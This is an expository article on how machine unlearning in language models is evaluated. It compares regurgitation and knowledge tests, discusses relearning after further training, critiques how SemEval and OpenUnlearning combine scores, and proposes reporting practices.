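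Membership inference was good at identifying which models had learned the facts, but its results for unlearned models changed easily. Rounding the weights often made traces of the facts reappear. An unlearned model that scores well at full precision may therefore score worse in the compressed version that a company deploys.

These rankings do not show whether regurgitation tests are more reliable than knowledge tests. Every measure used TOFU's questions and answers, so even the completion-based ones tested how well the model could complete an answer, not a document. The models were also small, and the rankings may change with other data.

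### Bringing the content back

Further training can also cause a model that passed both tests to fail them. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a brief round of training often restored most of what a model had seemed to forget, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed the information but left much of it in the weights. They classify results by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it damaged other knowledge. Irreversible forgetting without such damage was the hardest to achieve, and they found only one apparent case.

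How much a recovery proves depends on the text used for the extra training. Any model can learn a document by training on it, so recovery after training on the forget set is informative only if it is faster than a retrained model's. Recovery after training on unrelated text is stronger evidence that the model still held the document's contents, because that text could not have taught them.

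## How should the two results be combined and reported?

Evaluators should publish the two results separately, even if they also combine them into one score. A combined score helps rank methods, but it can't show that a model has stopped reciting a document and still answers questions about it. Researchers also need to report when they stopped the unlearning process, because both results depend on it.

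### How SemEval produced one score

Each SemEval team received 12 scores, from two tests on three kinds of document in both the forget set and the retain set. Ramakrishna and colleagues combined them with the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

task aggregate = 12 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₁₂)

They then took the ordinary average of three numbers: the task aggregate, the membership-inference score and the accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam.

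The team Mr. Snuffleupagus had a task aggregate of 0.387 and came fourth with a final score of 0.376. Its knowledge scores were only 0.415 on the forgotten stories and 0.566 on the forgotten real biographies. The table shows what would have happened if some of its scores had been higher. Ramakrishna and colleagues published only the first row, but the others follow from their figures:

| | Task aggregate | Final score |
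|---|---|---|
| **Published scores** | 0.387 | 0.376 |
| **Both weak forget-set knowledge scores raised to 1** | 0.417 | 0.386 |
| **Three lowest retain-set scores raised to 0.5** | 0.581 | 0.441 |

If the model had forgotten all of those facts, its final score would have risen by only 0.01, because low scores dominate a harmonic mean. The model's worst result, 0.145 for reciting the retained real biographies, adds 6.9 to the sum of reciprocals, while the 0.415 adds 2.4. The three lowest retain-set scores contribute more than half of the sum.

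The harmonic mean also stays the same when the two scores are swapped. A model that scores 0.95 for forgetting the text and 0.5 for forgetting the facts gets the same aggregate as a model with those scores reversed. A songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop printing her lyrics would much prefer the first model.

Recalculating the other aggregates reveals an apparent mistake in the published results. The 12 scores listed for ZJUKLAB give 0.834, which is YNU's published aggregate, and those listed for YNU give 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's. The detailed table probably swaps the two teams' rows. If so, YNU's model, not ZJUKLAB's, lost a third of its recitation of the retained stories and nearly half of its correct answers about them.

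### The case for a single score

A competition needs a winner, and one team will rarely beat another on all 12 scores, so the scores have to be combined into one. Using the harmonic mean to combine them also stops a team from making up for a very low score with a high one. If a ruined model scored 1 on all six forget-set tests and 0.01 on all six retain-set tests, its ordinary average would be about 0.5, but its harmonic mean would be 0.02.

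SemEval gave up this protection in the last step by using an ordinary average. The team ishumei-Chinchunmei had a membership-inference score of 0 and still came fifth. *OpenUnlearning* uses the harmonic mean in the last step as well. It ranks eight unlearning methods on TOFU by their scores for forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, and then ranks them again without privacy. The middle column shows what an ordinary average of the three published scores would give:

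| | All three, harmonic mean | All three, ordinary average | Without privacy, harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SimNPO** | 0.53 (1st) | 0.65 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| **RMU** | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (4th) | 0.53 (5th) |
| **Gradient difference** | 0.009 (8th) | 0.59 (2nd) | 0.87 (1st) |
| **Retrained model** | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Gradient difference comes last, second or first, depending on the formula. Without privacy, six of the eight methods beat the retrained model, because the forgetting score keeps rising as a model suppresses more, even after it has passed the retrained model's level. (The published table gives the retrained model 0.58 in the last column too, but its scores of 0.31 and 0.99 give 0.47.)

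A broken model can also get a high combined score. Xu and colleagues calculated a final score of 0.806 on the competition's public documents for ZJUKLAB's merged model, which answered questions with strings of sixes. The winning team scored 0.706 on the private documents.

Another approach is to set a minimum for some abilities instead of averaging them with the rest, as SemEval did with its MMLU cut-off. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents, which can search documents and use other tools, reveal personal data they are supposed to have forgotten. Its score gives credit for forgetting only if the agent is still usable. Besides ranking methods, it reports where the data leaked and what kind of failure it was. The top-ranked method changed with the base model, so a ranking based on one model may not apply to another.

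Requiring a minimum score can also influence the results. Most SemEval entries finished above the MMLU cut-off, and Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams tuned their methods to stop before their scores fell below it.

### When to stop unlearning

Many unlearning methods make repeated passes through the forget set, and both test scores can change with every pass. The MUSE rule was to stop once the retained score fell below the retrained model's, with a maximum of ten passes. Lee and colleagues published the number of passes for each run:

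| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient ascent** | 1 | 1 |
| **Gradient ascent, retain training** | 7 | 1 |
| **Gradient ascent, drift penalty** | 10 | 5 |
| **NPO** | 1 | 1 |
| **NPO, retain training** | 10 | 1 |
| **NPO, drift penalty** | 10 | 4 |

NPO with retain training ran for ten passes on the news articles and one on the books, so its results on the two collections are hard to compare. "Who's Harry Potter" has no unlearning passes, but it has a setting for how strongly to adjust the model's predictions. Lee and colleagues set it to 4 for the news and 256 for the books. This difference may partly explain why the method removed much more knowledge from one collection than from the other.

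The numbers of passes are hard to reconcile with the rule. The news target model started only 0.2 points above the limit, but three news runs lasted ten passes and ended about 10 to 15 points below it. Under the rule, all three models would have had to stay above the limit for nine passes and then drop sharply in the tenth. Lee and colleagues may have applied the rule more loosely than they describe.

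Stopping at the first drop in retained knowledge can also end training too early. Xu and colleagues tracked one of their SemEval models during training. For most of the first pass, its scores on both tests fell for both the forget set and the retain set. The knowledge score then recovered steadily and the regurgitation score unevenly, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was starting to treat the two sets differently. A rule that stopped at the first drop would probably have ended the run before this recovery.

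Using the same limit for every method does not guarantee a fair comparison either. In DUSK, some methods ended almost 20 points below the limit. Checking scores several times during each pass would reduce this problem. Jeung and colleagues also plotted recitation against knowledge after each pass, which shows whether a method removes the text before the facts or both together.

The size of each training step matters as much as the number of steps. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) compares methods at three learning rates, which set the step size, on models that handle both images and text. At the lowest rate, most methods barely changed the model. At the highest, the method with the lowest score on the forget set was also the furthest from the retrained model. On one benchmark, the method closest to the retrained model was different at each rate. The paper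 concludes that the result of a comparison at one learning rate depends as much on that rate as on the methods.

Researchers can also inflate their results by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. To avoid this, *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) chose a version of each model using only 15 responses and fixed that choice before running the full test.

The measure used to choose each method's settings also matters. *OpenUnlearning* tried 27 settings per method and chose the one that best balanced forgetting and usefulness. It left privacy out of this choice because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. But choosing this way favours settings that suppress the forget set heavily, which the final ranking then penalizes for poor privacy. Gradient difference might not have come last if its settings had been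 chosen differently.

### What to report

Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to report the two tests. A useful form could start with a table like this one, filled in for NPO with retain training on MUSE's news articles. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| | Target model | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forget set: regurgitation** | 58.4 (54.1–62.9) | 20.8 (18.5–23.7) | 1.2 (0.3–2.3) |
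| **Forget set: knowledge** | 63.9 (58.7–69.0) | 33.1 (26.8–39.5) | 54.6 (47.5–61.5) |
| **Retain set: regurgitation** | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Retain set: knowledge** | 55.2 (50.7–59.9) | 55.0 (50.3–59.8) | 40.5 (34.7–46.2) |

A report should give the scores on both tests, along with the scores of both reference models. Without the retrained model's score of 20.8, a reader could mistake the 1.2 for an excellent result. The reference scores also let readers calculate how much of the original gain is left on each test.

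In a real deletion request, the developer has no retrained model to compare against. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out that a developer who had one would not need to unlearn anything. The developer could instead run both tests on similar documents the model has never seen, such as newer articles from the same newspaper. The results would give a rough idea of how well the model can guess, but would not show which of the forgotten facts it could also have learned from the retain set.

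The report should also give both scores for the retain set. MUSE tests whether the model can answer questions about the retain set, but not whether it can still recite it. Without that recitation score, the damage to Mr. Snuffleupagus's model could have been mistaken for successful unlearning of the real biographies.

For the recitation test, evaluators should report the lengths of the prompt and the continuation, where they cut the documents, and how they scored the output. For the knowledge test, they should report what kinds of question they asked and whether they had used the same questions for unlearning. The *Challenger* experiment showed how much the kind of question can change the result.

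Researchers should also say which parts of the output they checked. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a filter kept a person's date of birth out of an agent's final answer, but the date still appeared in the agent's search results.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that unlearning methods almost always ranked in the same order whether they took one greedy answer per prompt or many random ones. One answer may therefore be enough to compare methods, but not to estimate how likely a chatbot is to reveal a patient's diagnosis. For random answers, evaluators should report the temperature and top-p. To estimate the worst of 64 answers, Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 and averaged over selections of 64, which gives a steadier estimate than generating only 64.

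Lee and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping. They randomly resampled the test results 9,999 times, allowing repeats, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the averages. In the table, the unlearned model's knowledge score is clearly above the retrained model's, but its interval overlaps with the target model's, so it is less certain that the unlearned model lost any knowledge of the forgotten articles.

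Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare models that answered the same questions. Yu and colleagues use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which two models had different results to test whether one leaked significantly more often. They chose their comparisons before running the experiments and corrected for the number of comparisons, since some differences will look significant by chance. They also combined results from several random seeds, because two runs of the same method can produce different models.

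The report should explain how the researchers unlearned the model, including the stopping rule, the number of passes, the learning rate and how they chose among versions. It should also give the size of the forget set. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, the models lost more of their retained knowledge. When the models unlearned four sets of articles one after another, this loss also tended to worsen with each set.

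Whether unlearning succeeded depends on what the request was meant to remove. The unlearning in the table worked if the publisher only wanted to stop the copying, though the model also lost some knowledge it was supposed to keep, but it failed if the publisher wanted the facts removed as well. Developers should state the aim before they run the tests, or they could claim afterwards that they only meant to remove whichever ability the model lost.
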